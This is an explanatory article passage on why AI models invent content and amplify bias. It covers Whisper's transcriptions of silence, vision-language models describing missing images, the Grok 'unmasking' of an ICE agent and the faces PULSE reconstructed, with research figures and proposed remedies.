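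Whether a clip produced text depended heavily on its length. When the researchers cut or extended 200 clips to set lengths, 52% produced text at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced different words at different lengths. In another test, they added silence or background sounds to 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Two-thirds of the inventions they detected after adding silence contained a phrase from their list of stock inventions. After adding sounds, only about a fifth did, and most of the others were loops in which Whisper repeated the same words.

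Barański and colleagues attribute the phrases largely to Whisper's training on video transcriptions. Many training clips of silence or closing music may have come with a caption such as "thanks for watching". A model that copied those clips faithfully would write the same words over silence, so by the working test from the first section this would be data bias.

The credit lines are the best evidence for this. People often say "thank you" at the end of a video, but hardly anyone reads out who made the subtitles. Whisper most likely learned that line from caption files that included it although nobody spoke it, so at least some of the training transcripts were probably wrong. However, the Amara credit makes up only about 0.5% of the inventions, and "thank you" could just as well come from clips in which somebody says it.

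Koenecke and colleagues offer a related explanation for the imitation of video presenters. They cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos. But OpenAI made those transcripts to train GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of what Whisper itself was trained on.

Wrong captions also can't explain the sentence about softened butter. It continues a recipe that the speaker had barely begun, so it is unlikely to have come from a caption for a silent clip. The decoder seems to have continued from its own previous words, which is gap-filling.

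Counting how many speechless clips in Whisper's training data had stray captions would settle the question. If Whisper writes text for a larger share of similar clips than the share captioned in training, the excess is bias amplification. Neither Barański and colleagues nor Koenecke and colleagues examined the training clips. Some were presumably labelled correctly as speechless, since Whisper could hardly have learned to use its "no speech" token otherwise.

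### Keeping Whisper quiet

The simplest remedy is to check for a voice before transcribing. Barański and colleagues measured the effect with the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken, so it can exceed 100% if a system adds enough words. On speech with other sounds before or after it, Whisper's rate was 104.8%. Removing the speechless parts with a separate voice detector called SileroVAD cut the rate to 8.0%. Deleting loops and stock phrases from the transcript alone cut it to 17.1%, and doing both cut it to 6.5%.

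A phrase filter can remove real speech, because people sometimes say the phrases that the system invents. The researchers therefore left everyday expressions off the list, including "thank you", the most common invention.

Other remedies act inside the network. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal numbers for speechless clips that produced text with those for clips that Whisper had correctly left blank. They found a few directions in which the two groups differed most, and removed the component along those directions while the model was running. This is a form of the steering described in the previous section. A gentler version makes the change only when Whisper's "no speech" probability is above a low threshold. Averaged over three model sizes and three collections of sounds, the share of speechless clips that produced text fell from 31.3% to 3.7%.

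However, Whisper also rejects some real speech. The gentler version discarded between 0.4% and 10% of speech recordings, depending on the model and test set. These recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks aloud. The figures are therefore weak evidence about speakers who pause for long stretches, who are the most likely to have real words deleted. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging doubtful segments for a person to check instead of discarding them.

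*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on Whisper's encoder, whose activations already contain information that helps distinguish the clips that will trigger invented text. Steering based on this information reduced the rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% in Whisper large-v3, and from 72.6% to 14.1% in the small version. The starting rate for large-v3 is more than twice the one that Barański and colleagues found, so the rate depends on the choice of clips and settings.

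### Questions about pictures that nobody supplied

Many chatbots are now vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked these models about pictures without attaching any. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes a nonexistent picture without expressing any doubt.

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin conditions to licence plates and paintings. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent each question as plain text with no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or showed some uncertainty. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. On average, the models confidently described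 the missing image more than 60% of the time.

The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. Nothing in the question favours either organ, so the difference must come from the models, and this counts as gap-filling under the working test.

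Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how often models described missing images. A common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The same models detected the missing image more often in the ordinary chat apps than through the developer interface, perhaps because the companies add safeguards to the apps. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the rates in the apps back to similar levels.

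In the medical experiment, the researchers also falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, then asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times each for a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases taken together were far more common than normal findings. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

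Gemini 3 Pro's response was partly excusable because the prompt falsely said that an image was attached. Software can create the same situation by accident if it records an attachment and the upload then fails.

The tendency to describe disease might come from bias in the training data. Medical images tend to enter textbooks and online collections because they show something notable, so a model that copied its training data faithfully would also describe disease too often. Asadi and colleagues did not compare the invented diagnoses with how often diseases appear in the training data, so it is unclear how much the model added to this bias.

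### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard tests of visual understanding. They define the *mirage score* as the percentage of a model's accuracy that survives:

mirage score = 100 × (accuracy without images / accuracy with images)

Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share they kept ranged from 60% to 99% across the tests and was generally highest on the medical ones.

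These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the pictures and 43.8% without them, a mirage score of 71%. If every question has five options, random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting that from both figures lowers the score to 57%, which is still high for a test of reading pictures.

The scores also don't show that the models failed to detect that anything was missing. The instructions for the multiple-choice tests required the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that followed them could not abstain. This is an extreme form of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

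Another experiment shows how well a model can answer questions about X-rays from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers, without the X-rays, from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. On a separate set of test questions, the model did better than every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

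The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could learn which answers usually went with which wording. The radiologists presumably had no such practice. The model's result therefore does not mean that it is good at radiology. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the test, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers in pretraining.

The researchers then tried to clean three of the tests by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions. Luck explains a good part of that, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right 49% of the time. On the questions left in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from blind guessing. The filter had evidently kept questions that were hard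 or misleading for these models, as well as those that need a picture. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned tests only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

### Leaked answers or an assumed image

Two of the experiments each isolate a different explanation. The fine-tuned Qwen model could not process images, so its success must come from clues in the text. The Phantom-0 questions are open-ended and have no correct answer to leak, so the replies show models presuming that an image is present. The benchmark scores of ordinary vision-language models could reflect either or both.

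Asadi and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking it to guess. Accuracy fell on all three tests they tried, even though the question text stayed the same. If leaked answers were the only cause, the new instructions shouldn't have mattered. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 subjects and worse in five when it wasn't told the image was missing.

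Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes. When it assumes there is an image, it can use hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing openly. That is possible, but the extra instruction also asked for a written reason and may have made the model more cautious in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify a mechanism. In a separate test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that some of the hidden patterns are things the model learned about the benchmark in training.

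*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for the two explanations inside two openly available models. The team classed an answer as mirage-like if the model gave it in very similar words with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise such answers from the model's internal numbers. To make sure the classifiers weren't just detecting the topic, the team used pairs of questions that asked the same thing about the same image in different words, only one of which had produced a mirage-like answer.

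Classifiers trained on these pairs were right 57–75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, where chance is 50%. A program that saw only the words of the answers scored 45–67%. Another classifier, which compared the model's internal numbers with and without the image, reached 97% in one case, but that result is weaker than it looks because the label itself depends on how similar the two answers are.

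Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question text helps a model find the right answer:

text advantage = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For one of the models, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less likely. Yet many answers on VQA-RAD were mirage-like, and almost all of these were to questions that a person could not answer without the scan.

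They propose that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from a false image represented inside the model, while the other tests mix these with answers taken from the text. They call this a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. A model could also give the same answer twice because it looked at the scan and found what it would have guessed without it. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove clues would make scores more meaningful but would not stop a model from describing an X-ray that failed to upload.

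### Why ordinary training does not teach models to notice

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that both problems follow from the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gives to the correct answer. They show that the best model that ignores images has an average penalty only slightly above that of the best model overall whenever the question already predicts the answer well:

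extra penalty = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H stands for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains. Suppose a picture always settles a yes/no question, and the answer is "yes" in 90% of the training examples. Ignoring the picture raises the model's average penalty by only 0.47 bits. If 99% of the answers are "yes", the increase falls to 0.08 bits, so training does very little to make the model use the picture.

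The second part of the argument concerns inputs that ordinary training leaves out. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the training examples always include the right picture, so nothing the model does with a blank or unrelated one can affect its penalty. This is a gap in the training data in the plainest sense. They suggest that a model fills it by averaging over the pictures that would normally go with the question:

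P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

The sum runs over all possible images. If most of the skin pictures that accompany questions about moles show melanoma, the model will tend to answer "melanoma". The formula would explain why the model favours disease, but it assumes that the model averages over images, which Ahmed and colleagues did not test directly.

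### Detecting a missing or mismatched image

One response is to check the model's input without changing the model. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a test with 19,004 pairs of questions and images. A quarter of the images are valid. The rest are blank, come from a different field, or belong to another question in the same field. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the questions with invalid images and GPT-5.4 about 97%. (The paper reports 57.3% and 72.6% because it divides by all the questions, including those with valid images.) These rates may be too high because the judge looked only for expressions of doubt, so a reply that correctly described an unrelated picture would count as a mirage.

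Asking the models to classify the image before answering helped the stronger ones a lot, lowering the rate to about 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24% for GPT-5.4. These models can evidently often tell that an image doesn't fit, but they don't check unless asked. The same instruction made no difference for BLIP-2, a much older and weaker model.

Miah and colleagues' detector uses CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a picture matches text. It compares the question with small patches of the picture at each layer of CLIP. If the picture matches the question, the agreement usually grows in the later layers. Alone, this method let through 10% of the invalid inputs. A version that also used the chatbot's own classification and some simple checks for blank images let through 8–10%, depending on the chatbot. The extra computation added only about 6% to the running time.

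False refusals are less prominent in the paper, but its figures allow an estimate of their rate. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full detector classified 88.4% of all inputs correctly and let through invalid images in 6.4% of cases. The remaining 5.2% must be mostly valid questions that it refused, because it hardly ever misclassified blank images. Valid questions are only a quarter of the test, so the detector refused about a fifth of them. By the same calculation, CLIP alone refused about a third.

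### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues instead added the missing cases to the training data. They showed the model each training question four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from a different field. For the last three, the correct output was a refusal with an explanation of what was wrong with the image. Before this, they trained the component linking images to the language model to match questions with the right images.

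They applied the method to ten openly available models, repeating some with different random starting values, for 15 training runs in all. The models gave mirages on 45–88% of the invalid inputs before training and 3–18% afterwards. The judge in this study had information about what the image showed, so it did not penalise a model for correctly describing an unrelated picture. A comparison with human ratings suggests that it still overcounted mirages.

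The most informative results come from training one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different selections of examples. These runs left out the preliminary matching stage:

| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image from same field | Mirages, wrong image from other field | Valid questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
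| Right and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training on correct examples alone made the problem much worse. This may be partly because the model learned to give short, direct answers, since instructing the original model to answer directly also doubled its overall mirage rate. Training with blank images stopped mirages on blank images but did not reduce them on mismatched ones. The blank examples fit both "refuse if the picture is black" and "refuse if the picture does not support the question", and the model learned something closer to the first rule. Teaching refusal in general, with questions that had no answer in a valid image, did not help much either, and the model needed training on mismatched images themselves.

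The bottom row also shows a drawback, since the model refused 22% of the questions it should have answered. With the full method, this refusal rate varied unpredictably from run to run. Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting values refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 3%, but the model refused 44% of valid questions and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 36%.

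Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and false refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this reduced false refusals from 29% to 10%, while the mirage rate was still only about 10%. Instructing the original model to abstain when it lacked evidence gave a worse trade-off, with 7% mirages and 38% false refusals. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, external detectors could match the trained model's mirage rate, but with fewer correct answers, because a detector can only discard answers, not improve them.

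The method also worked on MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, where mirages fell from 38% to 5% and accuracy on valid images barely changed. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe much the same idea applied to sound with Calm-Whisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on speechless audio with blank transcripts.

Wrong images from the same field, especially chest X-rays, remain the hardest case for every method. When Miah and colleagues swapped one chest X-ray for another, their CLIP-based score detected the swap no better than chance. Better training may not fix this, because a question such as "Is there fluid around the lungs?" could apply to any patient's chest X-ray. If a hospital's software attaches the wrong patient's file, the image and the question may contain no sign of the mistake, and only the patient's records can reveal it.

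## Faces reconstructed from blurred or masked pictures

On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. That month, users of the social network X uploaded stills from bystanders' videos and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform, to remove the agent's mask. Grok produced an image of a man in the same tactical gear with a complete, realistic face, inventing the part that the mask had covered.

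Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, describes several versions, in which the man points, smiles or holds his phone in both hands. One user wrote that Grok had removed the mask, but other posts presented the face as real and asked who the man was. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, quotes both kinds of post. He found no footage from the scene showing the agent without a mask.

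A false name soon spread with the pictures. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the name's origin was unclear, but by the next morning people were turning their anger on at least two men who shared it and had no link to the shooting. One owns a gun shop in Missouri and, according to Tuquero, resembles the man in the pictures. He said he had never been to Minnesota. Strangers attacked his Facebook page, and Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. The other man is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. News organisations have identified somebody else as the agent.

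Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who analyses digital images, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so an enhanced picture can be clear but useless for identifying anyone. The invented part of the Grok pictures was much harder to notice than a failed X-ray upload, because the uniform, the pose and part of the face came from a real video.

### Why many faces fit one picture

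A mask hides some pixels entirely, while blurring keeps a rough average of them. Enlarging a picture from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels means replacing each pixel with a block of 64 × 64, or 4,096 pixels. The original pixel is roughly the average of that block, which does not determine the individual values. For example, if four pixels have an average brightness of 100, all four may be 100, or two may be 0 and two 200.

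Most of the pixel combinations that shrink to a given small picture would look like noise. A model that has learned what faces look like can discard those, but many possible faces remain. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows a set of visibly different portraits that all shrink to the same small picture.

As with the smudged x in the first section, more training data can't reveal whose face was blurred or masked. A model that has to produce a face can average the faces that fit the picture, pick the most likely one, or sample one at random in proportion to how likely each is.

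Many older methods averaged the possible faces, because their developers trained them to minimise the squared error of each pixel, which favours the conditional mean, as in the weather models. The average of many sharp faces is a blurred face, which looks bad but is at least blurriest where the possible faces differ most. Menon and colleagues wanted to produce a sharp face instead.

### How PULSE finds a face

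PULSE, from a team at Duke University, needs no training of its own. It searches through the output of an existing face generator until it finds a face that shrinks to the blurred picture:

1. Take StyleGAN, a generator that researchers at Nvidia trained on a large collection of portraits from Flickr. It turns a list of 512 random numbers, z, into a face of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, G(z).
2. Pick a random list and generate the face.
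3. Shrink this face to the size of the blurred picture and measure the difference between the two:

   mismatch = ‖shrink(G(z)) − blurred picture‖

4. Change the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeat. The team used 100 rounds, which took about five seconds on one graphics processor.
5. Accept the face if the mismatch is below a small threshold. Otherwise, report that the search found no image.

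The search in step 4 has to be restricted, because it could otherwise arrive at numbers unlike any that StyleGAN received in training, and the output might no longer look like a face. A list of 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve, treated as a point in space, almost always lies at a distance from zero close to √512, or about 22.6, so PULSE searches only at that distance. StyleGAN normally feeds the same list to all 18 of its layers, but this gave poor matches, so PULSE lets the lists differ a little between layers and penalises large differences.

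PULSE treats a face as correct if it matches the small input picture when shrunk. It doesn't compare the face with the real one, so the face of a completely different person can count as correct.

The team's main quality test, in which forty people rated pictures from 1 to 5, did not check for likeness either. PULSE's faces averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs and 2.92 for the next best method. The university's news service, Duke Today (2020), said the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person".

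### The Obama picture and the dispute over its cause

On 19 June 2020, a Twitter user posted a link to an online demonstration of PULSE. The next day somebody tried it on a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. StyleGAN's training pictures showed mainly white people, he wrote, and the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, objected: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." (The AI Incident Database keeps a press report that quotes her post.)

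A summary in The Gradient collects many of the other replies. Charles Isbell pointed out that learning algorithms have inductive biases beyond those in the data. He also warned that LeCun's framing shifted responsibility away from the people who design algorithms. Yoav Goldberg wrote that systems often amplify a small bias in their data.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the choice of penalty for errors matters. In his example, a model trained on the whole US population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error. The example is doubtful, because if a pixel has one value in 80% of the faces that fit the picture and another value in the rest, squared error gives a blend of the two, while absolute error gives the majority's value. It still illustrates that the penalty can change the answer when the data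 stay the same.

LeCun answered that he had never called data the only source of bias. He listed the features, the model's architecture, its objective and its deployment as other possible sources. But he said data were the main source in modern networks, which learn their own features, and clearly the source in this case. Much of the argument then turned to how he had addressed Gebru, and by the end of June he had announced he was leaving Twitter, as Synced (2020) reported.

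LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions, since he was explaining why PULSE produced one kind of face and she was talking about harm. More varied training pictures might have changed the face that PULSE gave Obama, but they would not have protected the gun-shop owner in Missouri, because people there treated an invented face as evidence.

The PULSE team had its own account. Its first public note, in a copy kept on GitHub's *PULSE* page, acknowledges that white faces appeared much more often and says that the bias was probably inherited from the dataset. In a revised version of the paper, Menon and colleagues considered four explanations:

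- StyleGAN might place people of colour in regions that PULSE does not search. Searching at other distances from zero seemed to make no difference.
- The search might fail more often for people of colour. On a more balanced set of faces, it found a match for 79.2% of pictures of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic people. The team thought these differences too small to be the main cause.
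- The search might overlook suitable faces that StyleGAN can produce. Starting from many more random points did not seem to help.
- StyleGAN might itself produce mostly white faces. An earlier study had found that 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black, and the team favoured this explanation.

The success rates in the second test measure only how often PULSE found a matching face, not whether that face had the right skin colour, so they provide little evidence about the error that started the dispute.

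Contrary evidence on the third explanation also came from the artist Mario Klingemann. He got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN and the same Obama picture by changing the search, according to a Verge report kept in the AI Incident Database. He shared a handful of pictures and the team gave no counts by race, so neither result shows how much the search contributed.

### Picking the likeliest answer or drawing in proportion

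Suppose that 80% of the training faces belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that the people in the blurred pictures are split the same way. Suppose also that a blurred picture gives no clue to which group the person in it belongs to.

| Method | Results that show group A | A's members shown as A | B's members shown as B | Correct group overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws in proportion | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
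| Always picks the likeliest | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The first method reproduces the proportions of its data. The second adds 20 percentage points to group A's share. If half the people who submit pictures belong to B, 30 points of group A's excess come from the unbalanced training data (80% instead of 50%) and the other 20 come from the method.

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will prefer the second method, even though it never shows group B. As the last column shows, that method is right 80% of the time, while drawing in proportion is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

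A weak clue in the picture doesn't change this. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, give the example of a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. Suppose that a blurred picture is twice as likely to arise from a cat as from a dog. Then

P(dog | picture) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

and the likeliest answer is still a dog. The clue would have to favour cats by more than four to one to change it. A method that draws in proportion would return a cat a third of the time.

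Jalal and colleagues tested this with real pictures. They trained a newer StyleGAN on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then shrank 500 pictures of dogs and 125 of cats to 8 × 8 pixels. They enlarged these with PULSE and with *posterior sampling*, their name for drawing in proportion. Their version of it repeatedly adjusts a picture towards what is likely given the blurred input, and adds random noise at each step so that it does not simply settle on the likeliest picture. Both methods used the same generator:

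| | PULSE | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cats turned into dogs | 101 of 125 | 70 of 125 |
| Dogs turned into cats | 10 of 500 | 59 of 500 |
| Cats among all results | 34 of 625 (5%) | 114 of 625 (18%) |
| All errors | 111 | 129 |

Cats made up 20% of both the training data and the test pictures, but only 5% of the pictures PULSE returned. By the working test from the first section, PULSE's search added most of that difference. PULSE doesn't calculate which picture is most likely, and it only approximates the rule in the previous table. When the researchers shrank each picture to a single pixel, which reveals almost nothing, PULSE still returned 11% cats, while a strict version of the rule would return none.

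Jalal and colleagues then trained the generator on 80% cats and 20% dogs, which is close to the swap LeCun had imagined with pictures from Senegal. The errors reversed, as he would have predicted, and only 3 of PULSE's 625 results were dogs. The training data therefore determined which animal was underrepresented, but LeCun's critics were right that the data wasn't the only cause, because the search made the underrepresentation much larger than the data alone would have.

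The evidence for human faces is weaker. Posterior sampling preserved the features of Obama and four other people better than PULSE did, but the two methods used different generators, so the search may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers also counted errors on a larger set of faces, but grouped them by age and glasses, not by race.

Drawing in proportion got 56% of the cats wrong but only 12% of the dogs, because it made similar numbers of errors in each group and there were fewer cats. Giving both groups equal weight in the generator's training would equalise the error rates, and LeCun had recommended something similar. But someone then has to choose the groups. Jalal and colleagues prove that if the blurred pictures don't perfectly distinguish South Asian from East Asian people, no method can equalise the error rates under both a two-group division (Asian and white)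 and a three-group division (South Asian, East Asian and white). A South Asian person reconstructed as East Asian is counted as correct under the first division but as an error under the second.

Posterior sampling also gives a different answer on each run, so a user can see a range of faces that fit. Showing ten clearly different faces behind the agent's mask, instead of one, would have made it obvious that none of them was evidence. The PULSE team warned in 2020 that its faces showed nonexistent people and were unsuitable for identifying anyone.

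### Bias amplification in photo recognition

Amplification of this kind was known before PULSE. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a model that looks at a photograph and names the activity, the person doing it and the objects involved. For each activity, they calculated men's share of the people doing it:

men's share = men / (men + women)

They compared this share in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions for new photographs from the same source. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training set and 84% in the predictions. (The abstract's 33% and 68% are the approximate gaps between women's and men's shares.) Across all activities, the model increased the skew by an average of 5 percentage points. Where one sex made up more than 70% of the training examples, the average increase was 7.2 points.

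The model chose the highest-scoring answer for each photograph, so the arithmetic of the likeliest answer may explain much of this. Suppose that half the photographs show clearly who is cooking, and the model answers "woman" for all the others. If women are 67% of the cooks in both halves, the model's total is

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5%

which is almost exactly the observed figure. Zhao and colleagues did not count the unclear photographs, so this only shows that the mechanism could produce an effect of the right size.

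Their remedy also fits this explanation. They left the trained model as it was and changed how it chose its answers, with the aim of keeping men's share of each activity within 5 points of the training share across the test set. This reduced average amplification by about 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, it raised men's share only from 16% to 20%.

### Captions and apparent amplification

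An image generator starts from a prompt, so measuring amplification means deciding which training pictures correspond to that prompt. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its public training data. They used 62 occupations and prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", which do not mention the person's sex. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

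amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the distance from an even split grew by 15 points, from 25 to 40. The average increase over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But unlike the prompts, some training captions gave the person's sex, which people tend to mention when it is unexpected. Captions gave the sex for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. Women made up 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions mentioned sex, but only 10% in those whose captions did not. A prompt that just says "engineer" resembles the second kind of caption, and the share of women in the model's pictures matched the share in training pictures with such captions.

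Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the comparison step by step:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not mention sex | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last row is a lower bound, because many captions state the person's sex and the model follows them. The figure was 2.05 points for captions that did not state the person's sex.

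Most of the apparent amplification was therefore bias in the data that can't be found just by counting the pictures. A model that copied the captions and pictures faithfully would also draw mostly male engineers when asked for an engineer. The person who types the prompt sees 10% women whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Rewriting captions so that they mention a person's sex consistently, or not at all, might help more than adding pictures of female engineers whose captions all say "female".

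After both kinds of matching, the unexplained amplification was only 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The averages leave out occupations whose skew changed direction between the training and generated pictures. The researchers used CLIP, the picture-and-text network from the previous section, to judge sex in the pictures. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to read prompts, so biases in CLIP could affect both the pictures and the measurement.

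### Generators without prompts

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with captions by training generators without any text, on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes. They then compared how often each attribute appeared in real and generated pictures, using the same classifier (a program that assigns the labels) for both.

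The shares barely changed. On the celebrity photographs, they changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for attributes that are clearly present or absent, and 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees. These are absolute changes, so they include shifts towards balance as well as away from it.

Part of the larger figure may come from the classifier. When an attribute comes in degrees, many faces fall near the classifier's cutoff between yes and no, so a tiny change in the generated pictures can move many of them across it. The researchers found the biggest shifts in these attributes.

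The result suggests that a generator drawing freely can stay fairly close to its training proportions. This makes it more plausible that PULSE's search added a skew of its own, but the evidence is indirect. The study mainly tested *diffusion models*, the type behind Stable Diffusion, and did not include StyleGAN. The only other design it tested, BigGAN, changed the proportions more than the large diffusion model did, although its pictures were of similar quality.

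Zhang and colleagues also left out *guidance*, a common setting in image generators that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but vary less. They suspect, but did not test, that it increases bias by favouring typical pictures. If so, guidance would move a generator away from picking answers in proportion to their likelihood and towards picking the likeliest one.

### Measurements on newer image generators

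Recent audits still find large gender skews. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures, and in 57.6% of those for historically female occupations. Women's share of the pictures was, on average, 20 to 46 percentage points lower than their share in US employment statistics. The skew did not fall steadily with each generation, and the widely used SDXL was more skewed than the older version 1.5. A preliminary comparison suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five occupations.

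The direction of the skew varies between models. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports on 50 pictures from each model for each of 30 professions. In more than 110 of the 120 combinations of model and profession, the split between men and women differed significantly from even. OpenAI's DALL-E often favoured women. Developers may have adjusted it to produce fewer men, but the study did not test for that.

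Neither audit measures amplification, because neither compares the pictures with the training data. Suppose women hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 60% of a generator's pictures of it. The generator overrepresents women compared with an even split and underrepresents them compared with the workforce, but it doesn't amplify any imbalance in its training data if women also appear in 60% of the matching training pictures.

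Outsiders generally can't make that last comparison for commercial systems. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes an audit of 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Grok Imagine and Nano Banana Pro, that covered 51,300 pictures. Some of its prompts leave out the person's sex, occupation or ethnic group to reveal what each system shows by default. But the auditors tested the commercial systems as their companies had set them up, so a default could come from the training data, the model or a later adjustment by the company.

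Changing only the prompt can change a model's default. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men from "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women from "A photo of an attorney at work". *BAFIS* (2026) compares English and German prompts for DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. For most groups of occupations, the German prompts produced a smaller gender skew. But images from all three models skewed towards white skin in both languages, and more strongly in German.

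## Generated pictures that combine what the training pictures kept apart

An image generator can produce things that none of its training pictures show, such as a peacock eating ice cream or a hand with six fingers. The user probably asked for the peacock and will call the hand a mistake, but the generator may arrive at both in much the same way.

### Removing noise in steps

Most image generators are now diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a clean picture and has a neural network estimate what the clean picture was:

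noisy picture = clean picture + s × random noise

The value s sets the amount of noise. (Many versions also shrink the picture, which changes the formulas slightly but not the argument.) The network is trained on many values of s, from almost no noise to so much that the picture disappears. Training penalises squared error, so the ideal estimate is again a conditional mean: the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is.

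To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the clean picture, and the software moves part of the way towards that estimate:

new picture = estimate + (new s / old s) × (old picture − estimate)
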